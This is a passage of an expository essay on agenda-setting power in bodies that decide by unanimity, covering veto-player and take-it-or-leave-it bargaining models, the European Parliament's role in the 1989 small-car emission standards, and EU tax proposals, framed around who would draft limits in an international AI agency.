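# Agenda-setting power in international bodies that decide by unanimity, and who should hold it in an AI agency

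## How drafting a proposal gives power when every member can veto

Agenda-setting power is the influence a person or body has over a collective decision because it writes the proposal the others vote on. It exists in parliaments, company boards and town councils, and also in international organisations where every member can veto a decision. The drafter has influence even when any member can block a text, because there are usually many texts that all the members would prefer to no agreement. These texts differ a good deal in who gains from them, and the drafter chooses which one goes to the vote.

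In an international agency that set limits on advanced AI, the United States and China would each probably want a veto. Someone would still have to write the drafts, perhaps a director-general, a panel of scientists, or a chair that rotates among governments. Older organisations have tried all of these arrangements, and their records are easier to interpret with a simple model that political scientists built mostly to study legislatures.

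In that model the agenda setter, or drafter, is the person or body whose proposal the members vote on. The term does not refer to steering public attention. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, illustrates the difference with the Clinton administration's health care plan. The White House spent two years on the plan, but congressional committees then changed it in so many contradictory ways that it collapsed. Congress is the agenda setter, regardless of which issues get press coverage, because it settles the text of a bill and the president can only sign or veto it.

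### Unanimity and consensus

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. Consensus is looser, because a text passes without a vote if no member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works mainly by consensus (Hinrich Foundation, *Why does consensus decision-making now produce stalemate instead of cooperation*). In *What Consensus*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found that over 40 percent used consensus by 2012, after an abrupt rise that began around 1990. Strict unanimity was the least common rule in the data.

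Earlier researchers treated unanimity and consensus as the same rule, but Gould has good reasons for separating them. Under consensus, a government that mildly dislikes a text can stay silent and avoid taking responsibility for the result. Where the rules allow a vote if consensus fails, opponents may stay silent only because they know they would lose.

Consensus still gives a veto to any member determined to object, though. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, describes how WTO members have used it to stop both substantive agreements and routine procedure. A decision to add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules came before its General Council six times between March 2024 and February 2025. Van den Bossche recounts that the same member blocked it again, joined by South Africa and Türkiye, and that in February 2025 these members and a few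 others also stopped an agreement on electronic commerce that 66 members had asked for. The model below treats consensus as unanimity, which is a mild simplification when the members are great powers with strong views.

### Two governments on one scale

Suppose an agency has to decide how strictly to limit advanced AI, and every possible policy can be scored from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). The numbers in this example are invented. The current limits are at 10. The United States would most like 30, and China would most like 50.

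The status quo, here 10, is the policy that stays in force if no proposal passes. An actor's ideal point is the policy it likes best. The United States and China are veto holders (Tsebelis's term is "veto player"), so the status quo cannot change unless both agree. The usual assumption is that governments care only about a policy's distance from their ideal point. They prefer closer policies, and two policies equally far from it on either side are equally good.

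The United States' ideal policy is 20 points from the status quo, so it would accept any policy less than 20 points from that ideal, which means anything between 10 and 50. China's ideal is 40 points from the status quo, so it would accept anything between 10 and 90. The policies both would accept, those between 10 and 50, form the unanimity winset, the set of policies that every veto holder prefers to the status quo.

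A drafter who wants 30 proposes 30 and gets it. A drafter who wants 80 can get at most 50, because the United States would rather keep 10 than accept anything higher. Strictly, the proposal must be slightly below 50, since at exactly 50 the United States is indifferent between accepting it and keeping 10. A drafter who wants 5 proposes nothing. If no one else may make proposals, the agency then stays at 10 even though both governments want stricter limits.

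The drafter may also be one of the two governments. The result is 30 if the United States drafts and 50 if China does, even though the status quo and the vetoes are the same in both cases.

Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, a chapter on presidents and legislatures, uses a device that makes such calculations quick. Every actor has a mirror point: the policy as far beyond its ideal point as the status quo is short of it. If the status quo is *q* and the ideal point is *a*, the mirror point is 2*a* − *q*, and the actor accepts whatever lies between *q* and that point. Add a veto holder with a higher ideal point *b*. Its mirror point, 2*b* − *q*, lies further out and so sets no limit of its own. The winset therefore runs from *q* to 2*a* − *q*, and its width is

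2(*a* − *q*),

or twice the distance from the status quo to the nearest veto holder. In the example that is 2 × (30 − 10) = 40. The formula works for any number of veto holders so long as they all want to move in the same direction. If the status quo lies between two of them, one wants to go up and the other down, and no proposal can please both. The winset is then empty, a state that political scientists call gridlock.

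The table below keeps the two ideal points at 30 and 50 and moves only the status quo.

| Status quo | United States accepts | China accepts | Winset | Result if the United States drafts | Result if China drafts | Result if the drafter wants 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–60 | 0–100 | 0–60 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 10–50 | 10–90 | 10–50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20–40 | 20–80 | 20–40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
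| 25 | 25–35 | 25–75 | 25–35 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 35 | 25–35 | 35–65 | empty | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Adding a veto can leave the winset unchanged. If a third government with an ideal point of 40 gets a veto, nothing in the table changes, because its ideal point lies between those of the United States and China, and it likes any move that they both like. Tsebelis says that the existing veto players "absorb" such a member. But with the status quo at 10, a newcomer at 15 would accept nothing above 20, and the winset would shrink from 40 points to 10. So the number of vetoes in an agency matters less than whether some veto holder is nearly content with the status quo.

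### Which drafts survive amendment

So far the members could only say yes or no to the draft. Suppose instead that they can also amend it, but only if everyone agrees to the change.

A draft at 20 will not last, because both governments want stricter limits and can agree to raise the number. A draft at 40 will last, because the United States would object to anything higher and China to anything lower. The same is true of every draft from 30 to 50. These policies make up the Pareto set, meaning that no move away from any of them would please all the veto holders. On a line, the set runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest. The Pareto set also explains gridlock, since a status quo inside it is as hard to change as a draft there.

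A drafter who wants very strict limits will therefore propose 50, the upper edge of the Pareto set, and needs no rule against amendments to protect it, but one who wants weak limits of 20 does, because otherwise the two governments will jointly rewrite the text.

This protection works only when the draft is the default text and only an agreed amendment can change it. A draft at 40 doesn't have this protection in a body where a single objection removes a passage.

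### Two issues at once

A single scale leaves out trades across issues, which matter a great deal in treaty bargaining. Tsebelis draws the simplest two-dimensional case, with two veto players, A and B, as points on a plane. Each accepts any policy inside a circle that is centered on its ideal point and passes through the status quo. The winset is the lens where the two circles overlap. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which B can accept or reject but not change, A will choose the point in the lens nearest its own ideal, labeled P(A). If B makes the offer, the outcome is P(B).

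An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let the second dimension be the intrusiveness of inspections, again from 0 to 100, with a status quo of 10 on both scales. Government A wants limits at 50 and no more inspection than today. Government B wants inspections at 40 and no stricter limits than today. If the agency takes up the issues one at a time, nothing passes, because B vetoes any change in limits and A vetoes any change in inspections. If one proposal covers both, a deal is possible. A's ideal point is 40 points from the status quo, B's is 30 points from it, and the two ideal points are 50 apart. When A drafts, the best point for A that B will accept lies on the straight line between their ideal points, 30 points from B's, with limits at 34 and inspections at 22. When B drafts, limits come out at 18 and inspections at 34. Each drafter concedes just enough to make the package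 no worse than the status quo for the other side.

So a drafter can sometimes create a winset by combining two issues in one text, even when neither issue has one alone. The arithmetic depends on both governments weighting the issues equally and being willing to trade. A government that regards inspections as a matter of sovereignty may refuse whatever it is offered in return.

With two veto holders, the Pareto set is the straight line between their ideal points. Adding a third makes it a triangle, unless the third ideal point lies on the same line. A status quo inside the triangle cannot be changed. Tsebelis uses this triangle to describe the American system, with the president, the House and the Senate at the corners.

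When the drafter is itself a committee that decides by majority, it may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and so have no single favourite to propose. But Tsebelis reports that if the committee's members can make binding deals with each other, their proposal ends up close to the one a single drafter would have chosen.

### When drafting is worth nothing

In the table, the American and Chinese drafts differ by 20 points when the status quo is 10, by 5 points when it is 25, and not at all when it is 35. Tsebelis (2002) states the general result in *Veto Players*. The drafter chooses among the outcomes that the others would accept, so the drafter's power shrinks as the winset shrinks and disappears when no change is possible.

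A skilled drafter can find an agreement that every member would accept, and can occasionally create one by linking issues. But drafting can't move a status quo that some veto holder prefers to every available alternative, which is the main reason for caution about it as a cure for deadlock. The Hinrich Foundation's article attributes the WTO's stalemate to geopolitical rivalry, diverging economic priorities and the strategic use of vetoes. In the model, the first two correspond to ideal points drifting apart until the Pareto set covers most of the scale, and better drafting can't fix that. Changing the decision rule might help. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues found that international organisations with more majority decision-making are better at producing decisions, though great powers are unlikely to give up a veto for that reason.

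A drafter also loses power once its proposal passes. After the agency adopts 50, that becomes the status quo, and China would veto any further proposal because it has exactly what it wants. Drafting then gives no power until circumstances change. If an accident alarmed both governments, so that the United States now wanted 60 and China 70, the winset would run from 50 to 70 and the choice of drafter would matter again.

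### Take it or leave it

Most of these results rest on the strong assumption that members face one offer and are left with the status quo if they refuse it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal gave this model its standard form in 1978. As Miller summarises it, one actor proposes an alternative, and a second can only accept it or keep the status quo. The textbook case is a legislative committee that sends a bill to the floor under a closed rule, which forbids amendments.

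The drafter in this model gets almost all of the gain from agreement. A draft at just under 50 leaves the United States barely better off than it was at 10. Vetoes never happen in the model because the drafter anticipates them and trims the proposal, so a record without vetoes is poor evidence that the veto does not matter. Miller also considers a drafter who does not look ahead. This drafter would propose 80, the United States would veto it, and the agency would stay at 10 even though both governments preferred a range of other policies. Real drafters know only roughly what others will accept, so some of their proposals will fail in the same way.

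New York's school budgets come close to the pure model. In *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2022) describes about 750 elections a year in which officials propose a budget and voters pass or reject it. If voters reject it, officials get a second try, and if that fails too, a contingency plan holds spending to the previous year's level. Between 2015 and 2019, voters rejected 0.7 to 2.4 percent of first proposals each year. Rejections could be this rare because officials anticipate what voters will accept, or because most voters simply like the budgets.

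Unlike New York voters, diplomats can usually propose their own text, or reject a draft and wait for a better one.

### Counterproposals and threats

Suppose the United States drafts 30, China answers with a counterproposal of just under 50, and the conference ends that night. The United States must now choose between China's text and the status quo of 10, and it accepts China's text, so the power has passed to whoever wrote last. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, analyse committees whose members propose amendments in a fixed order. They prove that when the policies have a suitable natural order, the committee ends up with the last proposer's favourite from a limited set of stable policies. This result doesn't hold in other cases, and a member may even prefer not to have a turn at proposing. They also find that the set of policies the committee can't move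 away from may shrink when the rules require more votes, so we can't assume that a higher voting threshold always means more deadlock once members take turns.

A veto holder can also push back without drafting anything. Say China is drafting, and the United States announces that it will reject anything above 30. If China believes this, it proposes 30, which it still much prefers to 10. Miller shows that a believable threat gives the veto holder the first mover's advantage. Such a threat is hard to make believable, because China knows the United States would be better off accepting a final text at 45 than staying at 10. Miller's examples come from American politics, where a president may veto a bill he favours to make later threats more convincing.

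Unanimity encourages members to hold out, because the drafter can't replace a stubborn member's vote with someone else's, as they could under majority rule. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) trace the worry that unanimity tempts bargainers to "act tough" to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's work of the 1960s. Bargainers may commit to a hard line or pretend to oppose a deal they would accept. The drafter then has trouble telling whether a member's stated limit is real.

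If neither side can force a final choice on the other, Miller expects them to trade offers and vetoes until they settle between the two extreme results, which leaves the drafter with part of its advantage. If China drafts, the outcome would fall between 30, the result of a credible American threat, and 50, the result of a single final offer from China.

### When the drafter can try again

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies legislatures in which members cannot make counterproposals, but the drafter can make another proposal after each vote. Its main result is that under majority rule, in a wide range of settings, the drafter gets exactly or nearly the policy it likes best, whatever the initial status quo and however shrewd the voters are.

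Their opening example shows how. There are four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the drafter likes them in that order. The status quo is *z*. The three voters rank the policies as follows, best first:

- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

The drafter first proposes *y*, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to *z*, then *x*, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to *y*, and finally *w*, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to *x*. The outcome is *w*, although all three voters prefer the *z* they started with. Voters who look ahead reach the same outcome, because they can see in the first round that accepting *y* eventually leads to *w* and rejecting it leads to *x*, and a majority prefers *w* to *x*.

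Now give each of the three a veto. Voter 1 likes *z* best and blocks everything, so *z* stays.

Under unanimity, the drafter does no better with many rounds of proposals than with a single offer, because unanimous preferences can't go round in circles. If everyone prefers *y* to *z*, and everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then everyone prefers *x* to *z*, and the drafter could have proposed *x* in the first place. Majority preferences can go round in circles because a different majority can form at each step. Ali and colleagues prove, for any voting rule and a finite list of policies with no ties, that the outcome of many rounds is what the drafter gets by repeatedly making its best acceptable improvement. Under unanimity, the first such improvement is already the best one available.

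Their results on dividing money also show that the drafter needs more rounds to get everything it wants as the voting threshold rises. If passing a proposal takes *q* votes out of *n*, the drafter needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. With nine members, it needs three rounds if the threshold is six votes and nine rounds if the threshold is eight. At a threshold of nine, the formula divides by zero, and the theorem explicitly excludes rules that give any voter a veto.

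Going step by step can even hurt a drafter under unanimity. On the AI scale, the drafter who wants 80 can move from a status quo of 10 to 50 in one proposal. If it first secures an interim agreement at 25, its next proposal can go no higher than 35, because the United States is then close to the outcome it prefers. In this model, the modest first agreements that governments like to praise as a foundation for later ones sharply limit how much further the drafter can go, unless they also change what the governments want.

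Deadlines also affect the drafter's power, at least under majority rule. Ali and colleagues find that a drafter does best with several rounds and a known end date, and worst when talks can go on forever. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, had earlier found that when the drafter can always reopen a settled policy, the other members have reason to protect each other's benefits, which limits what the drafter can take. Under unanimity, members don't need to protect each other because each has a veto.

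### When the drafter does not know the limits

All of this assumes that the drafter knows what the veto holders want. In Evdokimov's model, only the voters know whether they want a large change or a small one, and the drafter may revise a rejected proposal once. One might expect this second chance to weaken the drafter. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells a durable good can't keep its price high, because buyers expect a cut and wait for it. Voters who know that the drafter is ready to compromise could likewise reject the first proposal and wait for a better one.

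Evdokimov shows that this need not happen when the bargaining is over policy, because voters who want some change can lose by waiting. Suppose the status quo is 10 and a single veto holder has an ideal point of either 20 or 40. The drafter, who wants the strictest limits possible, puts the chance of 40 at one in three. If a first proposal fails, the drafter will fall back on 30, which the veto holder accepts in either case. A veto holder that wants 40 finds 30 too weak by 10 points, so it will accept a first proposal of up to 50, which is too strict by the same amount. If the drafter proposes 50, a veto holder that wants 20 refuses and gets 30 in the second round. When delay does almost no harm, the average result is about 37. If the drafter could make only one offer, the average could be no higher than 30.

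The benefit depends on the two possible ideal points being far apart. If they were 30 and 40, the fallback would be 50. A government that wants 40 already finds 50 too strict, so it would reject any first proposal above 50. The drafter would then get only 50, as expected from Coase's argument.

With several voters, more than one outcome is possible, but Evdokimov finds that under unanimity, when the players are patient and the voters can talk to each other, the drafter never does worse than it would with one binding offer. Requiring more votes can sometimes help the drafter, even when the requirement rises from two votes out of three to all three. The fallback proposal then has to satisfy a more reluctant voter, so it is weaker, and voters who want real change accept more at the start to avoid it. This doesn't happen with only two voters, where the drafter always prefers to need one yes rather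 than two.

Evdokimov finds that when two voters deciding by unanimity cannot talk to each other, the right to draft is a disadvantage in some equilibria. Delegations at an international conference talk all the time, so this exception probably matters little for them. The model's assumption that the drafter wants more change than any of the voters is more restrictive. It may fit an ambitious secretariat, but it does not fit a chair whose own government holds a veto and is fairly happy with the status quo.

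## European Parliament amendments and the 1989 car emission standards

A drafter gains a lot from a rule that makes its text harder to change than to adopt. The European Parliament gained this advantage for part of European law in July 1987, when the Single European Act, a revision of the European Community's founding treaty, introduced the cooperation procedure. In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (1994), Tsebelis called the resulting influence conditional agenda-setting power, meaning the power to make proposals that are easier for the deciding body to accept than to amend. The best-known example is a dispute over exhaust from small cars.

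### How the cooperation procedure worked

Three institutions took part. The Commission, the Community's executive, drafted laws. The member governments voted on them in the Council of Ministers. The Parliament, which citizens have elected directly since 1979, had until then given only opinions that the Council could ignore. König and Pöter (2001), in *Examining the EU Legislative Process*, describe the steps:

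1. The Commission proposed a law, and Parliament gave a first opinion, usually with amendments.
2. The Council adopted a "common position". A qualified majority was enough if the Commission agreed with the text, but the Council needed unanimity to depart from the Commission's proposal against its wishes.
3. Parliament then had a second reading. If it approved the common position or did nothing, the Council could adopt the law by qualified majority. If an absolute majority of Parliament rejected the common position, only a unanimous Council could go ahead.
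4. Parliament could also amend the common position, again by absolute majority. The Commission decided which amendments to put into a revised proposal. The Council could adopt that proposal by qualified majority, but needed unanimity to change it.

If the Council did neither within three months, the law fell.

The twelve governments had 76 votes in total, and a qualified majority required 54. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, and Luxembourg had two. A revised proposal could therefore pass with up to 22 votes against it, but Luxembourg alone could block any change the Council wanted to make to it.

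Parliament's influence depended on the Commission. If the Commission rejected an amendment, governments could adopt it only unanimously, so any one of them could block it.

### Seven governments and a parliament

Tsebelis's model replaces the twelve governments with seven, placed on a line from less to more European integration. Each has one vote, and five votes make a qualified majority, which is almost exactly the same share as 54 out of 76. Here the governments are numbered 1 to 7 along that line, and each government's number is also its ideal point. Parliament and the Commission want more integration than any of the governments.

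Suppose the status quo is 1. Government 1 already has what it likes best, so the Council can't agree unanimously on anything else. Parliament needs five votes, and government 3 is the most reluctant of the five governments it can most easily win over. Government 3's ideal point is two steps from the status quo, so it will accept anything up to two steps beyond that point. Parliament proposes slightly less than 5, and the proposal passes.

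Now suppose the status quo is 0. Parliament does worse than before, even though government 3 dislikes this status quo more and so has more reason to leave it. All seven governments dislike 0, so they could unanimously agree on something between 0 and 2. In Tsebelis's model, government 3 can refuse Parliament's text and hold out for a unanimous deal at 2. That deal is one step from its ideal point, so it accepts nothing above 4 from Parliament.

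Tsebelis writes U(SQ) for the unanimity winset and Q(U(SQ)) for the set of policies that a qualified majority prefers to everything in U(SQ). Parliament can impose an amendment only if Q(U(SQ)) is not empty. When U(SQ) is empty, the governments compare the amendment with the status quo.

| Status quo | All seven would accept, U(SQ) | Five would prefer to any unanimous deal, Q(U(SQ)) | Best result for Parliament |
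|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | nothing | no change |
| 2 | nothing | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 1 | nothing | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 to 3 | nothing | a unanimous deal, 3 at most |
| −2 | −2 to 4 | nothing | a unanimous deal, 4 at most |

The status quo can fall in four zones. Between 3 and 5, no five governments agree on which way to move, so the status quo stays. Between 1 and 3, a unanimous deal is impossible, and Parliament gains as the status quo gets worse. Between −1 and 1, a unanimous deal becomes steadily more attractive to government 3 as the status quo gets worse, and Parliament loses. Below −1, government 3 could get its ideal point by unanimous agreement, so Parliament has nothing better to offer it.

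Parliament's power thus rises and then falls as the status quo moves away from what the governments want, which is the model's curvilinear property. The model also has an informational property, because Parliament rarely knows exactly what each government will accept. With a status quo of 1, the range of successful amendments is four points wide, so a cautious guess will probably land inside it. With a status quo of 0 or 2, the range is only two points wide, so Parliament needs to know the governments' preferences much better.

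Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, assume that the status quo sat exactly at the ideal point of the least integrationist government. From about 1966 to 1986 every government could in effect veto Community laws, so policy had moved only as far as the most reluctant one allowed. Parliament does best in the table's row for this status quo, because a drafter who needed only a qualified majority could move policy furthest from there.

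### From Denmark's veto to catalytic converters

European governments disagreed widely over car emission limits. *Liberal Environmentalism* (Ballor 2023), a history that draws on the archives of the European institutions, explains most of the differences by each country's car industry. Denmark and the Netherlands, which had no carmakers to protect, generally favoured strict limits. So did Germany, partly because its exporters already had to meet American standards. France and Italy built small, cheap cars, and a catalytic converter would have added a lot to the cost of each. British manufacturers had developed a "lean-burn" engine that saved fuel and was cheap to make but met only weak limits.

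In 1985 the governments reached a compromise with separate limits for large, medium and small cars. Denmark thought it too weak and vetoed it. The text was still stuck when the Single European Act took effect (Arp 1992, *The European Parliament in European Community Environmental Policy*). The Commission then changed the legal basis, presenting the same compromise as a measure for completing the internal market, which now required only a qualified majority. This allowed the Council to adopt it on 3 December 1987, although Denmark and Greece voted against it.

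The choice of legal basis was itself a valuable power. Arp reports that the Commission took the Council to court over a directive on waste from the titanium dioxide industry because the governments had changed the directive's legal basis to one that gave Parliament a smaller role.

The 1987 directive postponed a decision on further tightening the limits for small cars, those with engines under 1,400 cubic centimetres. In February 1988 the Commission proposed to hold small cars to the same limits as medium-sized ones. In September Parliament asked for much stricter limits, which would have forced manufacturers to fit three-way catalytic converters, the most advanced technology then available. The Council ignored this request, and its common position of November 1988 kept roughly to the Commission's numbers and promised to tighten the limits again by the end of 1991. Denmark, Greece and the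 Netherlands voted against it as too weak, but they had only 13 votes and needed 23 to block it.

By the time Parliament was due to vote again, in April 1989, Carlo Ripa di Meana had replaced Stanley Clinton-Davis as environment commissioner. Clinton-Davis had turned down Parliament's demands the first time, and some regarded his successor as a green pioneer. Parliament had also shown that it would carry out a threat. In October 1988 it had rejected a common position for the first time, on protecting workers from benzene, after the Commission refused its amendments. At least one government sided with Parliament, so the Council could not override the rejection, and the Commission withdrew the proposal.

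Some members now threatened to reject the car text as well. A few days before the vote, the Commission offered to bring forward some deadlines and make the standards compulsory. The day before the vote, Ripa di Meana also offered limits that basically met Parliament's demands of the previous September, and urged members to write them into the common position. Parliament did so on 12 April, dropping two of its earlier demands and staying within what the Commission had said it would support.

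Garrett and Tsebelis quote Francis Jacobs, Richard Corbett and Michael Shackleton's account of what came next. The Council could adopt the revised text by qualified majority. It could weaken the text only by unanimity, but at least three governments agreed with Parliament. It could also let the whole law fall, which would have left carmakers with a divided market and no idea which standards to build for. A "reluctant majority" adopted the text, at a possible cost to buyers of about £300 per small car.

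The result was Directive 89/458/EEC, which the Council passed in July 1989. It brought European limits into line with American ones. The limits were to apply from 1992, later than the 1991 date Germany wanted but earlier than the 1993 date Britain had supported.

Denmark, Greece and the Netherlands had 13 votes between them, which was too few to block a weak standard in November but more than enough to stop the other governments from diluting a strict one in the summer. The case clearly illustrates the mechanism Tsebelis described.

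The majority may have been less reluctant than the phrase suggests, though. Ballor found that most of the big European carmakers, with the exception of Peugeot-Citroën, had by then told the Commission they could accept stricter standards if these gave them access to more and larger markets. Governments had less reason to resist the standards once their own carmakers were willing to accept them.

### What the count of amendments shows

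Tsebelis also counted Parliament's amendments to the 208 proposals it dealt with under the cooperation procedure from 1987 to 1991. Parliament made 2,734 amendments at first reading and 716 at second reading. Of those 716, the Commission took up 366 (51 percent) and the Council accepted 194 (27 percent).

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. The Council needed unanimity to remove an amendment from the Commission's revised proposal. Yet even if the Commission supported all 194 accepted amendments, another 172 that it supported did not become law. Some of the proposals containing them may have lapsed or been pending. In the remaining cases, the governments must have agreed unanimously to remove the amendments, which suggests that unanimity was easier to reach than the car case implies.

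The count also doesn't measure how much the successful amendments mattered, since one may correct a definition and another may make every small car in Europe more expensive. König and Pöter cite two attempts to assess substance. Tsebelis and Anastassios Kalandrakis judged fewer than 30 percent of amendments insignificant, while Amie Kreppel found that technical amendments were more likely to succeed than others. If both findings are right, most of the amendments Parliament proposed were important, but the minor ones were more likely to be accepted.

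The success rate of amendments has other problems as a measure of Parliament's influence. Parliament could propose extra amendments it expected to lose, which would lower the rate without lowering its influence. The Council may have wanted some of the accepted amendments anyway. The Commission can also write what Parliament wants into the first draft, which leaves no amendment to count.

### Was the Commission the real agenda setter?

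In *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, a direct reply to Tsebelis, Moser (1996) argues that the original analysis was either incomplete or wrong about the decision rules. Moser holds that, on a more accurate reading, the Commission is the agenda setter because it drafts first.

If everyone knows what everyone else wants, a Commission that looks ahead leaves Parliament nothing to add. Any amendment that the Commission prefers to the Council's common position and that a qualified majority would accept could have gone into the Commission's original proposal, and the Council would then have needed unanimity to take it out. König and Pöter report that Christophe Crombez came to a similar conclusion. He found that the right to amend gave Parliament no more power than its old right to a non-binding opinion, unless Parliament knew something the others didn't or preferences changed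 along the way.

On this view, Parliament's real power was to reject proposals. After a rejection, the governments could adopt the proposal only unanimously, rather than by qualified majority. A Parliament that wanted less change than the Commission did could therefore force the Commission to offer something all the governments would accept. This power was of little use to a Parliament that wanted more change, since it would normally prefer even a weak law to none.

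Moser argues that Parliament's amendments could succeed because the constraints on Parliament sometimes changed between the first draft and the second reading. In *The Co‐operation Procedure in the EU*, Hubschmid and Moser (1997) apply this explanation to the car standards and find that it accounts for Parliament's influence there.

The chronology gives them a good deal of support. Parliament wanted much the same limits in September 1988 and in April 1989, but it succeeded only the second time, after the Commission had changed its mind. Ballor gives several reasons for that change that had little to do with amendment rules. There was a new commissioner. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria had adopted the American standards, and both Ripa di Meana and the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, thought this put pressure on the Community to follow. European elections were also due in 1989, and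 green issues were prominent in them.

But Parliament itself caused part of the change. According to Jacobs, Corbett and Shackleton, members made clear that they would reject the common position if the Commission did not accept their amendments. A Parliament that cared about clean air could reasonably have preferred no directive to a weak one, because a common directive would have stopped countries such as Denmark from setting stricter standards of their own. The benzene vote six months earlier also gave the Commission reason to take the threat seriously. It's impossible to tell from one case how much of the Commission's change of mind was due to the threat and how much to Sweden, the elections and Ripa di Meana's own convictions.

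Tsebelis (1996), in *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, replied that Moser's conclusions rest on two restrictive assumptions, a single dimension and complete information, and on a misreading of the treaty. He also cited thousands of amendments, most of them accepted at first reading, a stage at which Moser's model gives Parliament no role.

The assumption of complete information faces a strong objection. Garrett and Tsebelis observe that if all the actors knew each other's preferences, the first proposal would satisfy everyone and the procedure would never reach its last stages. In practice, most proposals did reach them. The Commission must therefore often have misjudged what it could get, so a Parliament with better information or a better sense of timing could have influenced the outcome.

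The thousands of amendments are weaker evidence. The Commission loses nothing by accepting a suggestion it agrees with, so Parliament doesn't need a special voting rule to get such a suggestion accepted. The Council was also harder to persuade than the Commission. Arp quotes a 1988 report by Parliament, which found that only about 40 percent of its first-reading amendments had made it into the Council's common positions.

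The two sides agree that amendments failed without the Commission's support, but disagree about whether Parliament made any difference once it had that support. The 1989 car emissions case suggests that it sometimes did, mainly by changing what the Commission was willing to support.

### Testing the models against each other

Researchers also disagree about what reluctant governments compare a proposal with. In Tsebelis's model, they compare it with the unanimous deal they might get by holding out. Moser, Crombez and Bernard Steunenberg assume that they compare it only with the status quo. If the status quo is 1, no unanimous deal is available, so both versions predict 5. If the status quo is 0, Tsebelis predicts 4, but on the other assumption government 3 would accept anything up to 6, and if it is −1, anything up to 7. On that assumption, the drafter does better as the status quo gets worse,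 until the drafter gets its own ideal point, and the curvilinear property disappears.

König and Pöter tested the rival models on four proposals, on subcontracting, pregnant workers, working time and free movement. They took each government's position from the minutes of Council working groups and divided the proposals into 78 issues. Tsebelis and Garrett's model predicted 71 percent of the outcomes correctly, Steunenberg's 72 percent, and Crombez's and Moser's 73 percent each, so the best and worst models differed by only one or two issues.

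Even these scores make the models look better than they are. All the models predict no change when a decisive actor prefers the status quo, and change when every decisive actor wants it, and most of their correct predictions came from these situations. Parliament had a chance to use agenda-setting power on 27 of the 78 issues and a veto on only two. The models were right about 13 of the 27.

König and Pöter combined the issues within each proposal into a two-dimensional map, like the one for limits and inspections in the previous section. Q(U(SQ)) was empty for all four proposals on these maps, so Parliament could not have made a winning amendment of the kind Tsebelis described. König and Pöter conclude that the Council often decided by consensus even though it was free to vote, and that the models overestimate the power of the Commission and Parliament. This is consistent with the failure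 of at least 172 amendments that the Commission supported.

Four proposals are a small sample, and one of them, on free movement, was still pending when the paper was written. The paper also takes a government's last statement in the minutes as its sincere position, which is risky because professional negotiators may hide what they want.

Garrett and Tsebelis give a second example, which points the other way. Three directives from 1989 and 1990, on workplace safety, machinery and display screens, went beyond the existing rules in every member state. A Council that always sought consensus is unlikely to have adopted them unless the reluctant governments cared very little about the subject. But the example can't show whether Parliament or the Commission was responsible, since both wanted strict rules.

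The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. Parliament could sometimes move the law well beyond what most governments had first chosen, as it did with cars. This required a sympathetic Commission, a few governments that would refuse to water the text down, and a majority unwilling to let the law fail. These conditions probably did not often occur together.

### When adoption itself needs unanimity

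Parliament's advantage came entirely from the difference between the 54 votes needed to adopt its text and the 76 needed to change it. That advantage disappears if adoption also takes all 76, as in a body where every member has a veto. A government that dislikes the text can then block it alone, instead of having to persuade the other eleven to help rewrite it.

In the example of the seven governments, a drafter who needs unanimity can achieve less than Parliament could under the cooperation procedure. With the status quo at 1, Parliament could get 5, but a drafter who needs all seven votes cannot change the policy, because government 1 already has the outcome it prefers. With the status quo at 0, Parliament could get 4, and the drafter could get at most 2.

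As the status quo gets worse still, a drafter making a single final offer under unanimity can get more, up to 3 if the status quo is −1 and up to 4 if it is −2. The drafter must stay inside the unanimity winset, but no other deal is available, so a worse status quo only helps. In Tsebelis's model, by contrast, a very bad status quo hurts Parliament, because it makes a unanimous deal attractive and so gives government 3 an alternative to Parliament's text.

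A directive on air pollution from power stations and other large combustion plants gives some idea of how Parliament fared under the older arrangement, in which it gave only an opinion and the Council needed unanimity. The Commission proposed the directive in late 1983, and the Council adopted it in November 1988, five months before the vote on small cars. Arp reports that Parliament proposed 22 amendments. The Commission took up eight of the less important ones, and the Council kept three. These dealt with definitions or allowed governments to set shorter deadlines. Parliament's demands for compulsory shorter deadlines and for limits on more types of plant failed.

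The comparison with cars is imperfect because governments had strong national interests in their power stations and might have blocked strict limits under the cooperation procedure too. But the power stations are the closer parallel to an AI agency in which the United States and China each had a veto. In such an agency, a government that preferred the status quo could still veto a draft that the rules protected from amendment.

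## European Commission proposals that every government must accept

Most European law no longer needs unanimity, but tax law still does. The European Commission drafts it, and any of the 27 governments can veto the draft, as any of the twelve could veto the power station rules in the 1980s. Tax law therefore provides a long record of a permanent secretariat drafting for members who all hold vetoes.

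### Who may write the text and who may change it

Article 115 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers national laws that directly affect the internal market, including company taxation, and requires the Council to act unanimously after hearing Parliament's opinion. Article 113 sets the same rule for indirect taxes such as value added tax (VAT). Under Article 293, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only unanimously. A tax proposal is therefore as hard to adopt as to amend, so the Commission lacks the advantage Parliament had on car emissions.

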